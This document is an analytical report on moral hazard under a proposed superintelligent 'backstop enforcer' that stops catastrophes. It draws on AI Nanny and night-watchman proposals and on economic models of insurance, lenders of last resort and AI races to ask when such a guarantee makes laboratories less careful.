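# Moral hazard under a last-resort enforcer that guarantees against catastrophe

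## What is a backstop enforcer, and what would moral hazard mean for it?

A backstop enforcer is an authority strong enough to stop any catastrophe, which acts only when the people, firms, laboratories and states beneath it (its lower-level actors) have failed to prevent one. No such authority exists, but several writers on AI have proposed building one, usually as a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human) with a limited list of tasks. Moral hazard is the economist's term for taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. People have long made this complaint about bank rescues and generous insurance. It seems to apply to a guarantee against catastrophe too, because actors who expect the enforcer to step in have less reason to be careful.

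Suppose a laboratory has trained a powerful new model and must decide how long to test it. Six more months of testing would probably uncover any dangerous failures, but the laboratory would lose revenue and perhaps its lead over a rival. Without an enforcer, it has at least one strong reason to wait, since a disaster would hit its own staff and owners along with everyone else. If everybody expects an enforcer to shut the model down before it can do large-scale harm, the model is as dangerous as before, but the laboratory no longer expects to suffer the disaster. Its remaining reasons to wait are the chance that the enforcer comes too late and whatever the enforcer does to laboratories whose models it has had to shut down. Releasing early starts to look like a low-risk way for the laboratory to find out whether the model was safe if the enforcer only switches the model off and lets the laboratory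 try again, but it looks much worse if the enforcer confiscates the laboratory's computers.

Much therefore depends on the enforcer's mandate, the rules for when it may act, what it may do and what it may impose on those it stops.

### The AI Nanny and the night watchman

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed an "AI Nanny", a machine about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would keep dangerous technology under control while humanity works out how to bring about a good Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence runs far ahead of our own. It would have access to worldwide surveillance systems, command a huge force of robots, and prevent anyone from developing technologies that threatened its ability to do this work. It would also avoid any action that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it beforehand, and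 it would hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admits is somewhat arbitrary. The follow-up paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also allowed for a version that holds off the Singularity forever.

The AI Nanny is more than a backstop, because Goertzel also wants it to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. He compares it to a clever, friendly person who supervises the projects of a room full of chimps and would notice a dangerous project early and end it. He does not say what would then happen to the people behind the project.

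The night watchman, proposed by an alignment researcher in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025), comes closer to a pure backstop. It is an artificial superintelligence (ASI) named after the night-watchman state that Robert Nozick popularised, a government that only protects people from violence and theft and keeps its monopoly on force. The ASI would take on those duties between states, perhaps as the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China. It would stop invasions, genocide, large-scale bioterrorism and the building of rival superintelligences that might overpower it. National governments would still handle one-off murders and small disputes. The major powers could amend the ASI's duties or retire it, but only by consensus.

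The researcher adds some duties that fit only a broad idea of keeping the peace, such as blocking premature claims to space and preventing extortion in negotiations. One commenter called such additions poison pills that no major power would accept.

In the text's example, if Russia prepared to invade Poland, the night watchman would first tell Russia that the invasion could not succeed. If Russia invaded anyway, the night watchman would destroy Russia's weapons without injuring anyone. It would either prevent rival AI projects from training their systems or audit the resulting systems, perhaps with close oversight of the training. It would also keep improving itself so that it could safely let others build more capable systems over time. The researcher mentions no fines or ban on trying again. The intervention cost, meaning what an actor loses when the enforcer stops it, would therefore vary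 widely. An invader would lose its army's equipment, while a laboratory might face only the delay and nuisance of an audit.

Moral hazard depends partly on whether the enforcer prevents projects or audits them. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) reports Daniel Dewey's distinction between a proactive first AI, which keeps anyone else from creating one, and a reactive first AI, which lets others proceed and only limits the danger. A reactive enforcer leaves far more room for carelessness, because people can't be careless with a project they were never allowed to start. That room grows with the enforcer's intervention threshold, the level of danger at which its mandate lets it act.

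Moral hazard doesn't come up in Goertzel's essay, the night-watchman post or the readers' comments on either. Goertzel answers more than a dozen objections, about whether anyone could build the machine, whether its goals would stay fixed and whether its makers would add a secret override. Althaus's *LINK* (2011) brought the essay to the forum LessWrong, where the discussion was similar. One commenter there pointed out that Britain introduced its present income tax in 1842 as a temporary measure and has renewed it every year since, which gives reason to doubt that a handover would happen after 200 years. More recently, Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes putting an enforcer aboard every craft that leaves to settle another star system. It lists the main drawbacks as locking in a bad code, a single flaw shared by all the enforcers, and lost freedom and privacy. These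 worries are all about the enforcer, not about how everyone else behaves once it is there, which is the concern in moral hazard.

Two comments under *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* come close to raising the problem of moral hazard. One commenter observed that the possibility of war as a last resort shapes how states bargain today, and asked what would replace it if the night watchman ruled out war. Another asked whether the night watchman would intervene when a state attacks a persecuted group that then tries to secede. Neither asked how the guarantee might change behaviour beforehand, but their examples suggest how it could. A government that doesn't have to fear invasion can treat its neighbours worse, and a group that expects to be rescued may secede sooner than it otherwise would.

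The post considers one response to the enforcer's power when it says it would be rational for Russia to back off. This is deterrence, which works on someone who intends to do what is forbidden. A careless laboratory doesn't intend to cause a disaster, but allows the chance of one to be higher than it could have been, so it has no plan to abandon when warned that disasters will not succeed.

We can't infer much from this omission, because both proposals are sketches focused on more urgent problems. Goertzel wanted to gain time before the Singularity. The night-watchman post assumes that people can build an AI they trust, and it focuses on getting through the arrival of superintelligence without a war or another catastrophe.

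### Moral hazard, risk compensation and a third usage

Suppose a house has old wiring and a 2% chance of burning down, at a loss of $200,000. An electrician could bring the chance down to 1% for $1,000. Without insurance, the repair is worth making because it saves the owner $2,000 on average. With full insurance, the owner pays for the repair but the insurer gets the savings, so an owner who looks only at the money leaves the wiring alone. Insurers respond with a deductible, a part of every loss that the customer must pay. Here the deductible would have to reach $100,000, half the loss, before the repair paid for itself, which suggests that people may need to carry a large share of a loss before it changes what they do. Krugman and Wells conclude in their Macmillan economics textbook that people usually cannot buy full cover for a home or car, even when they would like to.

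In the strict sense, economists speak of moral hazard only when the insurer also cannot observe the carelessness. Worldwide surveillance might let the enforcer observe it.

Risk compensation, by contrast, means using a system more dangerously because someone has made it safer, whoever bears the loss. The usual example, repeated in *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, is the driver who responds to a safer car by driving more riskily, even though the driver would still be the one hurt in a crash. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* defines risk compensation more tightly, as one behaviour lowering the probability of a bad event and thereby inducing another behaviour that raises it. That definition leaves open how large the second effect is. The claim that people return to their original level of risk is a separate and much stronger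 hypothesis called risk homeostasis.

Medical writers often conflate moral hazard with risk compensation. *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening* treats "moral hazard" as another name for risk compensation, and its example resembles the position of people living under a watchful enforcer. If a search engine offered to screen its users' queries for signs of disease, some users might put off seeing a doctor because they assumed it would alert them in time, even though nobody else had taken over the cost of their illness.

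A backstop enforcer would involve both ideas. An insurer moves a loss from one party to another, while an enforcer that acts in time prevents the loss, and in that respect it is more like better brakes than fire insurance. But a driver who uses some of the added safety to go faster mostly endangers herself, whereas if a laboratory tests less because the enforcer is there, and the enforcer fails, nearly all of the loss falls on people outside the laboratory. That is why "moral hazard" is the right name for the problem. Because the enforcer also resembles better brakes, evidence about seat belts and rescue services is relevant alongside evidence about banks.

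AI safety writers also use the term in another sense, which is best set aside here. Arbital's *Moral hazards in AGI development* uses it for the temptation for those who direct an advanced AI to use it for bad ends, such as declaring themselves "God-Emperors". That danger comes from holding power over the enforcer, and it would remain even if everyone living under the enforcer were perfectly careful.

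### Why central banks are the usual comparison

Banks take deposits that customers can withdraw on any day and lend the money out for years. If enough depositors want their cash at once, even a bank whose loans are sound can run out, and selling those loans in a hurry for whatever price it can get may ruin it. A lender of last resort is a central bank that lends to banks in a crisis when nobody else will. It can't run out of money in a panic because it can create more of its own currency. In ordinary times it leaves lending decisions to the banks. A backstop enforcer is in a similar position, since it holds overwhelming strength in reserve and everyone under it knows that. The standard complaint about lenders of last resort is that a bank counting on the emergency loan may keep less cash and make riskier loans, and this complaint applies just as easily to the enforcer. The comparison is weaker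 on what happens afterwards, because an emergency loan keeps the bank in business, while the night watchman would leave the invader without weapons.

The central bank put is investors' belief that the central bank will ease policy whenever markets fall far enough, by cutting interest rates or buying bonds. It is named after the put option, which limits its owner's losses by giving them the right to sell an asset at a fixed price however far the market falls. Investors believe they have similar protection for free, though it has no contract behind it and isn't tied to any particular bank. Traders used to call it the Greenspan put, after Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006. Investors may keep relying on it even if central bankers deny making any such promise. This suggests that lower-level actors would respond to an enforcer's past behavior as well as its written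 mandate. If the enforcer has twice stepped in below its official threshold, people will expect it to do so again.

### Backstops that pay, rescue or stop

Much of the confusion about guarantees comes from treating different kinds of backstop as one. An insurer pays after the harm. If a customer's house burns down, for example, the money makes up for some of the loss. There is already a literature on this kind of backstop for AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses moral hazard at length and, for the most advanced systems, favors a "narrow, deep and restrictive" insurance mandate over a broad and permissive one. Insurance is limited as a backstop against catastrophe, because after a large enough one there may be nobody left to pay or to collect.

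A lender of last resort, like a lifeguard or an allied army, rescues an actor in danger. The rescue prevents the harm, and the actor who took the risk usually keeps most of what they had. By contrast, police who disarm a gunman stop a dangerous actor by force, and that actor loses at least the means to continue.

The night watchman would act like the police toward Russia and like the allied army toward Poland. The same intervention would take away Russia's weapons and save Poland's independence, so it could make Russia more cautious and Poland less so. The laboratory is harder to classify. If the enforcer shuts down a model that has escaped the laboratory's control, it uses force against the model but also rescues the laboratory, whose staff would have died with everyone else. Whether the laboratory experiences this mainly as a rescue or mainly as a punishment depends on the intervention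 cost. Evidence from banking therefore applies best to enforcers that leave the laboratory's project intact, and rather poorly to those that take it away.

An enforcer that uses force may also cause the opposite problem, over-restraint, where people give up safe and worthwhile activity for fear of being stopped. In the AI race modeled in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), punishing every developer who takes risks can leave society worse off when the risk is low and faster innovation would have benefited everyone.

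## When does a guarantee against catastrophe make an actor less careful?

A guarantee that makes a laboratory careless won't necessarily lead to more catastrophes, because the enforcer also stops most of those the carelessness would have caused. This report uses a small invented model to separate these two effects. Its numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy and don't estimate anything real.

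### A worked model

An actor spends an amount x on care. A near-catastrophe is a course of events that would end in catastrophe unless the enforcer stopped it, and its probability is e^(-x). This probability is 100% with no care, 37% with one unit of care and 14% with two. Each additional unit reduces the remaining risk by about 63%.

The enforcer stops a share q of near-catastrophes in time (the catch rate). When it fails, the actor suffers its private loss L, which is usually far smaller than the world's loss. When it succeeds, the actor pays only the intervention cost C. The actor's expected loss in a near-catastrophe is therefore

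D = (1-q)L + qC.

The actor chooses x to make x + e^(-x)D as small as possible, which is the cost of care plus the expected loss. It keeps buying care until the last unit saves exactly what it costs. That happens when e^(-x)D = 1, so near-catastrophes occur at a rate of 1/D and catastrophes at a rate of (1-q)/D. (This holds when D is above 1. Below that, care isn't worth buying at all.)

Now let L be 100 and compare a world without an enforcer to one whose enforcer catches 90% of near-catastrophes.

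| Intervention cost C | D | Spending on care | Near-catastrophes | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcer | 100 | 4.6 | 1% | 1% |
| -5 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 18% | 1.8% |
| 0 | 10 | 2.3 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 55 | 4.0 | 1.8% | 0.18% |
| 100 | 100 | 4.6 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 190 | 5.2 | 0.53% | 0.053% |

If the actor took as much care as before, the enforcer would cut catastrophes from 1% to 0.1%. But with C = 0, where the enforcer switches off the laboratory's model and lets the laboratory try again at no loss, the actor halves its spending on care and near-catastrophes become ten times as common. The enforcer stops nine in ten of them, so catastrophes stay at 1%, which economists call a full offset. The actor benefits from the lower spending, but everyone else faces the same danger as before.

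With C = 50, the actor is less careful than it would be alone, but this only partly offsets the enforcer's protection, and catastrophes fall to 0.18%. With C = -5, the loss of care more than offsets the protection, and catastrophes nearly double. A negative C means that the rescue leaves the actor better off than if nothing had gone wrong, as might happen if the enforcer repaired a laboratory's faulty model and returned it.

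In this model, the guarantee reduces care whenever C is below L, but it makes catastrophes more likely only when C is below zero. When C is between zero and L, the actor is less careful, but catastrophes are still less likely than they would be without the guarantee. Evidence that a guarantee makes people less careful is therefore not enough to show that it does harm.

Even a small intervention cost can lower the catastrophe rate substantially. The rate can be written as 1/(L + Cq/(1-q)), where L is the actor's private loss from a catastrophe, C is the intervention cost and q is the catch rate. With a 90% catch rate, q/(1-q) is 9, which means the actor expects nine interventions for every catastrophe. Each unit of intervention cost therefore lowers the rate as much as nine extra units of private loss. A cost of about 11, a ninth of what the actor would lose in a catastrophe, is enough to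 halve the rate.

Improving a free enforcer helps little by comparison. If C is zero and the catch rate rises from 90% to 95%, near-catastrophes double to 20% and catastrophes remain at 1%. Further improvements up to a catch rate of 99% also make near-catastrophes more likely and leave catastrophes at 1%. At 99%, the actor spends nothing on care and near-catastrophes are certain. The actor then has no care left to cut, so raising the catch rate to 99.9% reduces catastrophes to 0.1%.

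The model holds L fixed. But a guarantee may also make the actor's future more secure and so more worth protecting, which would raise L and tend to make the actor more careful.

### How much depends on the shape of the risk

The borderline at C = 0 depends on the assumption that each unit of care removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. If the first precautions instead remove most of the risk and later ones add little, the chance of a near-catastrophe might be 1/(1+x). Without an enforcer, the actor then accepts a 10% risk. With an enforcer that catches 90% of near-catastrophes and leaves the actor no worse off, near-catastrophes rise to 32% but catastrophes fall to 3.2%, so the actor's reduced care offsets only part of the enforcer's benefit. Even if a rescue leaves the actor better off by 5, catastrophes reach only 4.3%.

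Early spending can also achieve less than later spending, for example if a containment system is of little use until it is nearly complete. If the chance of a near-catastrophe is e^(-x²/4), catastrophes occur 0.43% of the time without an enforcer and 0.60% of the time with a free one. Although nobody profits from being rescued, the actor's spending cuts more than offset the enforcer's protection, because they remove the spending that did the most good.

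When C is zero, which of these cases applies depends on whether a further unit of care removes a smaller, equal or larger proportion of the remaining risk. Hause (2006), in *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Safety Regulations*, likewise traces the size of the offset to a single coefficient of diminishing returns, and derives the conditions under which the offset is more than full. Hause also finds that stronger risk aversion makes the offset relatively larger. Testing an AI model probably has diminishing returns, since testers tend to find the common failures first, and that would favour a partial offset. It's less clear that containment has diminishing returns.

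Real responses could also be less smooth than these. *The Basic Analytics of Moral Hazard* (1988) finds that even in the simplest possible insurance market, with very well-behaved assumptions about preferences and accidents, a customer's effort can jump or reverse direction as the terms of the policy change. Small changes to an enforcer's mandate might therefore have no effect at first and then a large one.

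Actors also sometimes take care by delaying, but delay doesn't always reduce risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a laboratory that, by slowing down, reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge but spends more months exposed to that level's dangers. An actor who hurries because of a guarantee could therefore, in principle, run less total risk.

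Whether a safety measure makes people less careful depends on how it works. *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities* (Hoy and Polborn, 2014) separates measures that shrink a loss, such as seat belts, from measures that make the loss less likely, such as better brakes. A measure that shrinks the loss always reduces how much care is worth taking for an individual. Better brakes can increase it, because an attentive driver benefits more from them than an inattentive one. An enforcer with a low intervention cost is like a seat belt for the actor, since it reduces the actor's loss from a near-catastrophe. An enforcer that also told laboratories where their models were dangerous would be more like better brakes, because it could make each hour of their own testing more productive.

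Hoy and Polborn also consider what happens when one person's care protects other people. A free improvement in safety can then leave everybody worse off. To illustrate, suppose ten laboratories each have the risk curve from the containment example, and a catastrophe at any one of them means that each of the ten loses 100. When a free enforcer arrives, each laboratory saves about 1.3 on care. But each now faces the slightly higher risk created by all ten, which adds about 1.6 to its expected losses. All ten are therefore worse off than they would be without the enforcer, even though each made a sensible choice for itself.

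### What if the actor overrates the enforcer?

So far the actor has known the true catch rate. Suppose instead that, in the original model with C = 0, the actor believes the enforcer catches 98% of near-catastrophes when it really catches 90%. The actor then expects to lose an average of 2 from a near-catastrophe, and takes so little care that near-catastrophes occur half the time. The enforcer misses a tenth of them, so catastrophes occur 5% of the time. This is five times the rate without an enforcer, because the enforcer fails five times as often as the actor expects.

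A substantial intervention cost makes this mistake much less harmful. With C = 50, the same false belief raises catastrophes only from 0.18% to 0.20%, because the actor now fears the intervention more than the catastrophe. This may be a stronger reason for an intervention cost than the full offset is, since actors would have few chances to learn how often an enforcer against catastrophe fails.

An enforcer could also distort what actors believe about their own projects. The essay *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* compares safety effort to a thermostat because warning signs make companies and governments more aware of risk, so they put in more effort, which makes warning signs rarer, and effort then falls. If an enforcer stopped near-catastrophes quietly, laboratories would see fewer warnings and might conclude that their models were safe. They would then take less care,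 even if they gave no thought to being rescued. An enforcer that published every intervention would avoid much of this.

### When the laboratory attempts something more dangerous

The actor in the worked model responds to a guarantee by spending less on care. It could instead keep its precautions and build something more powerful, which is how the laboratory behaves in a model that Trammell (2024) set out in *Notes on risk compensation*. People outside the laboratory do an amount S of safety work. The laboratory does none, and chooses only A, a measure of how capable its AI is and how widely it deploys it. (Trammell's own letter for this is C, which has nothing to do with the intervention cost.)

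The chance of surviving the deployment is e^(-A/S). The laboratory values a catastrophe at zero and survival at A + k, where k is how much better life without the AI would be than the catastrophe. It therefore chooses A to maximise its expected payoff, e^(-A/S)(A + k). Increasing capability, A, raises the payoff from survival but lowers the chance of surviving, and the expected payoff peaks at A = S - k. If S is smaller than k, the laboratory deploys nothing.

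When k is zero, the capability that the laboratory chooses, A, equals the amount of safety work, S. Doubling the safety work therefore doubles the capability, and the chance of survival stays at 37%. When k is above zero, which Trammell considers the more typical case, more safety work lowers the chance of survival. A laboratory that finds AI too dangerous deploys nothing, so survival is certain. More safety work tempts it to deploy, and the chance of survival falls from 100% toward 37%.

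Trammell explains this by comparing the laboratory to a shopper. When carrots become cheaper, a shopper may buy more carrots and no more potatoes, or even fewer potatoes. The laboratory wants both capability and survival, and safety work of this sort lets it have more capability for the same risk. It may respond by taking more capability and leaving its chance of survival no better, or even worse.

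The backfiring depends on greater capability always bringing further gains. If the gains run out at some point, the laboratory stops increasing capability there, so nothing offsets further safety work. The table compares, for k = 1, a laboratory without a limit to one that gains nothing from going beyond A = 3.

| Safety work S | A without a limit | Survival | A with a limit of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
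| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

With the limit, survival first falls and then recovers. Trammell illustrates this with flying. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once people were flying regularly, further improvements made each flight much safer, because passengers have little to gain from a pilot who flies recklessly.

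Trammell expects the offset to be partial in most real cases, partly because people take time to respond to a safer system. One commenter argued that AI developers weren't holding back much for safety's sake. If so, safety work couldn't make them much less careful. Trammell broadly agreed that this was true in 2024, but expected restraint to matter more once developers could build systems that promised enormous benefits but carried a large risk.

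A backstop enforcer differs from Trammell's safety work in that a laboratory it shuts down survives but doesn't get the benefits of its AI. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that the laboratory in the model receives k whenever the enforcer stops it. It then chooses A = S - (1-q)k. With k = 1, S = 2 and a 90% catch rate, the laboratory nearly doubles its capability, from 1 to 1.9, yet the chance of catastrophe falls from 39% to 6%. If S is 1 instead, the laboratory would deploy nothing without an enforcer, but with one it sets A at 0.9, which raises the chance of catastrophe from zero to about 6%.

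The first model leaves out this way for a guarantee to do harm because it assumes the actor always has a project under way. The rule that catastrophes rise only when C is negative therefore applies to actors who would have gone ahead anyway. For actors who would have stayed out, or come very close to staying out, even an enforcer that takes away all the gains of a failed project can make catastrophes more likely.

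### Rivals and other partners

Competition gives a laboratory another reason to respond to added safety by moving faster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing for a technology that gives the winner a decisive advantage. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and perhaps learn more. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1. Losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by a smaller amount, which measures the enmity between the states.

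In one example, with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind holds back. Above 20%, the leader waits too, and if the other state catches up, both deploy the weaker version. A safety improvement that lowers the risk past either threshold therefore raises the overall chance of disaster, because at least one state stops holding back. Below 17%, neither state is holding back, so any further improvement lowers the overall chance of disaster.

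Greater enmity never makes the race safer in this model. But it makes safety improvements more likely to help, because bitter rivals are already taking the risks that an improvement might otherwise have led them to take. The pattern also holds when a disaster harms only the state that caused it, and when there are more than two rivals.

This suggests that an enforcer that stops few disasters could be worse than no enforcer. If it stopped one disaster in three and left the states no worse off, a 24% risk would fall to 16%, just below the point where both states deploy everything. If it stopped 90% of disasters, the same risk would fall to 2.4%, far below the dangerous range. These figures are only illustrative, since they borrow the example's thresholds, and an enforcer that confiscated the technology would change the race itself.

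Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a related model by the same three researchers and two colleagues, in which competition between firms can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. For a breakthrough to reduce safety overall, it must improve safety at every level of performance, and a particular formula must decide who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation therefore considers that outcome highly unlikely in practice.

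Companies that work together can also rely on each other's precautions. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Without regulation, the developer invests in safety because a safer product earns more. If a regulator requires only the specialist to reach a minimum level of safety, the developer can invest very little and leave the specialist to make up the difference. When the minimum is weak, the final product can be less safe than it would be without regulation. Setting suitable minimums for both companies avoids this problem and can leave both better off.

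The specialist is in a similar position to an enforcer required to keep risk below a fixed level. Such an enforcer would work harder whenever laboratories worked less, so a laboratory's own care would not change the final risk. The worked model instead assumes a fixed catch rate, so every near-catastrophe an actor prevents still makes a catastrophe less likely.

All these models assume that actors respond to the size of the risk they face, but there is some experimental evidence against this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps ahead instead of 1 and immediately paid more, but it raised the chance of a private setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending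 on the group.

Players chose unsafe development about as often at 60% as at 90%. In exploratory analyses, they were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so and when they were falling behind. If laboratories behave the same way, a guarantee would reduce their care less than the models predict, but raising the intervention cost would also do less to restore it. A laboratory that did become less careful because of the guarantee could lead its rivals to do the same.

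The comparison between 60% and 90% is a weak test of a good enforcer, though. A free enforcer with a 90% catch rate would cut a 90% risk to 9%, a drop closer to the gap between the highest-risk and lowest-risk groups. Players in the 10% group chose unsafe development more often, but after the first round the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the state of the race and the opponent's last move.

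## How can a guarantee make actors more careful?

A guarantee can make an actor more careful by giving the actor a more secure future to protect, making the actor's own precautions more effective, or letting other people see how careless the actor has been. These effects counteract moral hazard, but they depend on conditions that a backstop enforcer might not meet.

### A future worth protecting

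A guarantee can make a bank more careful by raising the value of its future profits, which it loses if it fails. Suppose a deep recession would ruin the bank however carefully it had lent. Its future profits are then worth less today, and it has less reason to protect them by turning down a risky loan at a high interest rate. If the central bank promises to rescue banks in deep recessions, and only then, those profits become more secure. The bank can still lose them by lending badly in ordinary times, so it has more to lose from its own mistakes and more reason to turn the risky loan down.

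This is the value effect. The promise still creates some moral hazard, because a rescue in a recession saves badly run banks along with the rest. Levy Yeyati and Cordella (1999), in *Bank Bailouts*, a working paper published as a journal article in 2003, showed that the value effect can outweigh this moral hazard. For that to happen, the central bank has to commit in advance, and sufficiently bad shocks have to be possible.

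Suppose a laboratory earns 10 a year. Each year it has a 5% chance of closing for ordinary reasons and a 10% chance that someone else's catastrophe destroys it. Its expected total earnings are therefore about 67, which it would lose if one of its own projects ended in catastrophe. An enforcer that stops 90% of near-catastrophes cuts the danger from others to 1% a year, which raises the laboratory's expected earnings to about 167. The table applies the worked model's original risk curve to one of the laboratory's projects.

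| What the enforcer does | Expected loss from a near-catastrophe | Near-catastrophes | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcer | 67 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Stops only other people's | 167 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Stops everyone's, at no cost to the laboratory | 17 | 6% | 0.6% |
| Stops everyone's, and the laboratory loses its future if it caused the danger | 167 | 0.6% | 0.06% |

An enforcer that stopped only other people's catastrophes would be closest to the central bank's promise. The laboratory would get no help with its own mistakes, and would take more care because it had more to lose. If the enforcer also stops the laboratory's own near-catastrophes and lets it carry on, near-catastrophes become four times as common as without an enforcer. Catastrophes still fall to 0.6%, whereas the same guarantee left them unchanged when the private loss was fixed.

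Unlike a central bank, which can let a reckless bank fail, an enforcer can't let a reckless laboratory cause a catastrophe, because everyone else would suffer too. It can only vary what happens after it intervenes, so that bystanders keep everything and the laboratory that caused the danger loses something. The value effect and the intervention cost then work together, and catastrophes fall to 0.06%. But the enforcer would have to find out who caused each near-catastrophe and resist calls for leniency. Cordella and Levy Yeyati (2004), in *Country Insurance*, warn that political pressure can favor indiscriminate rescues, and they prefer an explicit rule to the usual deliberate vagueness about who will get help.

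That paper extends the argument to governments that might receive emergency loans from bodies such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A government decides how much effort to put into reforms, which hurt it politically now but make it less likely to become insolvent later. It may have no insurance, insurance against every insolvency, or insurance that pays only after a bad outside shock. Insurance encourages effort by preserving some of the benefit of reform, but it also discourages effort by sparing the government the political damage of a crisis.

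If a crisis would do the government little harm, insurance against everything and insurance against only outside shocks both produce more reform than no insurance. If a crisis would do more harm, insurance against everything produces less reform than no insurance, but insurance against outside shocks still produces more. If a crisis would be very harmful, the uninsured government usually reforms most. This last case is worrying for an enforcer that guarantees against catastrophe, because fear of catastrophe already gives actors a strong reason to be careful. The exception is a shock that would bankrupt the country whatever its government had done, since insuring against it removes no discipline. For a laboratory, the closest equivalent is protection from disasters it could not have prevented.

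Insurance also changes which reforms a government prefers. Cordella and Levy Yeyati distinguish reforms that help mainly in good times, such as deregulation, from reforms that soften a crisis, such as requiring banks to hold more cash. Insurance tends to encourage the first kind and replace the second. By analogy, a laboratory under an enforcer might work harder on making its models reliable, which customers pay for, and neglect containment and shutdown procedures that duplicate the enforcer's job.

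The value effect is also weak for actors who don't expect to last long. If the laboratory in the example had a 50% chance of closing each year for ordinary reasons, the enforcer would raise its expected earnings only from about 17 to 20. A start-up running out of money, or a laboratory that expects a rival to win the race soon, would be in roughly this position. The enforcer could even lower the value of a laboratory's future if the mandate permanently bans the projects the laboratory hoped to profit from most.

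A guarantee can make a bank more careful by lowering the interest it pays. *Government Guarantees, Transparency, and Bank Risk-taking* (Cordella, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2016) models a guarantee that protects a bank's lenders. Protected lenders accept lower interest, so the bank keeps more of the profit when its loans succeed and has more reason to monitor its borrowers. This can make the bank safer if most lenders can't see how much risk it takes. Lenders who can see the risk would otherwise charge a riskier bank more, and the guarantee removes that discipline. In one simulation, the guarantee reduced monitoring only when lenders who could see and price the risk held more than 38.5% of the debt.

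These results assume that the bank's capital, the money its owners have at stake, is fixed. Banks that choose their own capital hold some of it to reassure lenders. Guaranteed lenders need less reassurance, so the bank holds less capital and then takes more risk because its owners have less to lose. The simulations suggest that, over a broad range of conditions, this outweighs any gain from cheaper borrowing. A binding capital requirement stops the bank from reducing its capital in response to the guarantee.

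This suggests that the value effect could disappear if a laboratory can arrange to have little to lose, though it doesn't refute the 1999 result, which concerns rescues after shocks that banks can't control. The laboratory might, for example, put its riskiest project in a thinly funded subsidiary or pay out its earnings as they arrive. Its staff can't protect their own lives this way, but in the enforcer's world they would expect to survive most near-catastrophes anyway. Cordella and colleagues also find that a bailout that benefits the people who control the risk always weakens their incentives, compared with one that protects only lenders. The next section discusses some evidence from German banks on whether the value effect matters in practice.

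### When other people's failures waste one's own care

A bank may neglect its own safety when other banks could bring it down. *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance* (Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski, 2014) compares such a bank to a passenger on a plane that will probably crash, who has little reason to avoid fatty food. A parachute would give the passenger a reason to think about cholesterol again, and a rescue policy can give the bank a reason to attend to its own safety, which the paper calls the systemic insurance effect.

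Suppose a laboratory's future is worth 100, and extra testing would cost 10 and lower its own chance of ruin by 15 percentage points. If nobody else can ruin the laboratory, testing saves it 15 on average, more than it costs. But if others' recklessness has a one-half chance of destroying everything, testing helps only in the half of cases where that doesn't happen. It then saves 7.5 on average, so the laboratory skips it. A guarantee that stops the others' catastrophes raises the saving back to 15, which makes testing worthwhile again.

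However, the enforcer will also rescue the laboratory from catastrophes it causes itself. If a rescued laboratory keeps 20 of its 100, testing saves 15% of the other 80, which is 12, and is still worthwhile. If it keeps 40, testing saves only 9 and the laboratory skips it, though that is still more than the 7.5 that testing saved without the guarantee. The guarantee reduces the benefit of testing only if a rescued laboratory keeps more than half of its value.

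Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski derive the same condition from a model of two banks. Each bank chooses how closely to monitor its loans, but if one fails, it may cause the other to fail too, however good the other's loans are. The government may rescue a failing bank, which prevents this contagion but leaves the bank's owners with a share of the profits they would have made. For a given level of care at the other bank, a greater chance of rescue makes a bank more careful if its risk of failing through contagion is larger than that share.

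Carelessness spreads in this model because each bank has less reason to monitor its loans when the other is likely to fail. Requiring owners to put up more of their own money helps, but even a bank with no debt takes too much risk because it ignores the danger it creates for the other. A rescue policy that leaves the owners of failed banks with very little can correct this directly. Corsetti, Guimaraes and Roubini (2003), in *International Lending of Last Resort and Moral Hazard*, make a similar argument about governments. A panic among creditors can ruin the results of a costly but desirable policy, so a government may attempt the policy only if it can count on emergency loans.

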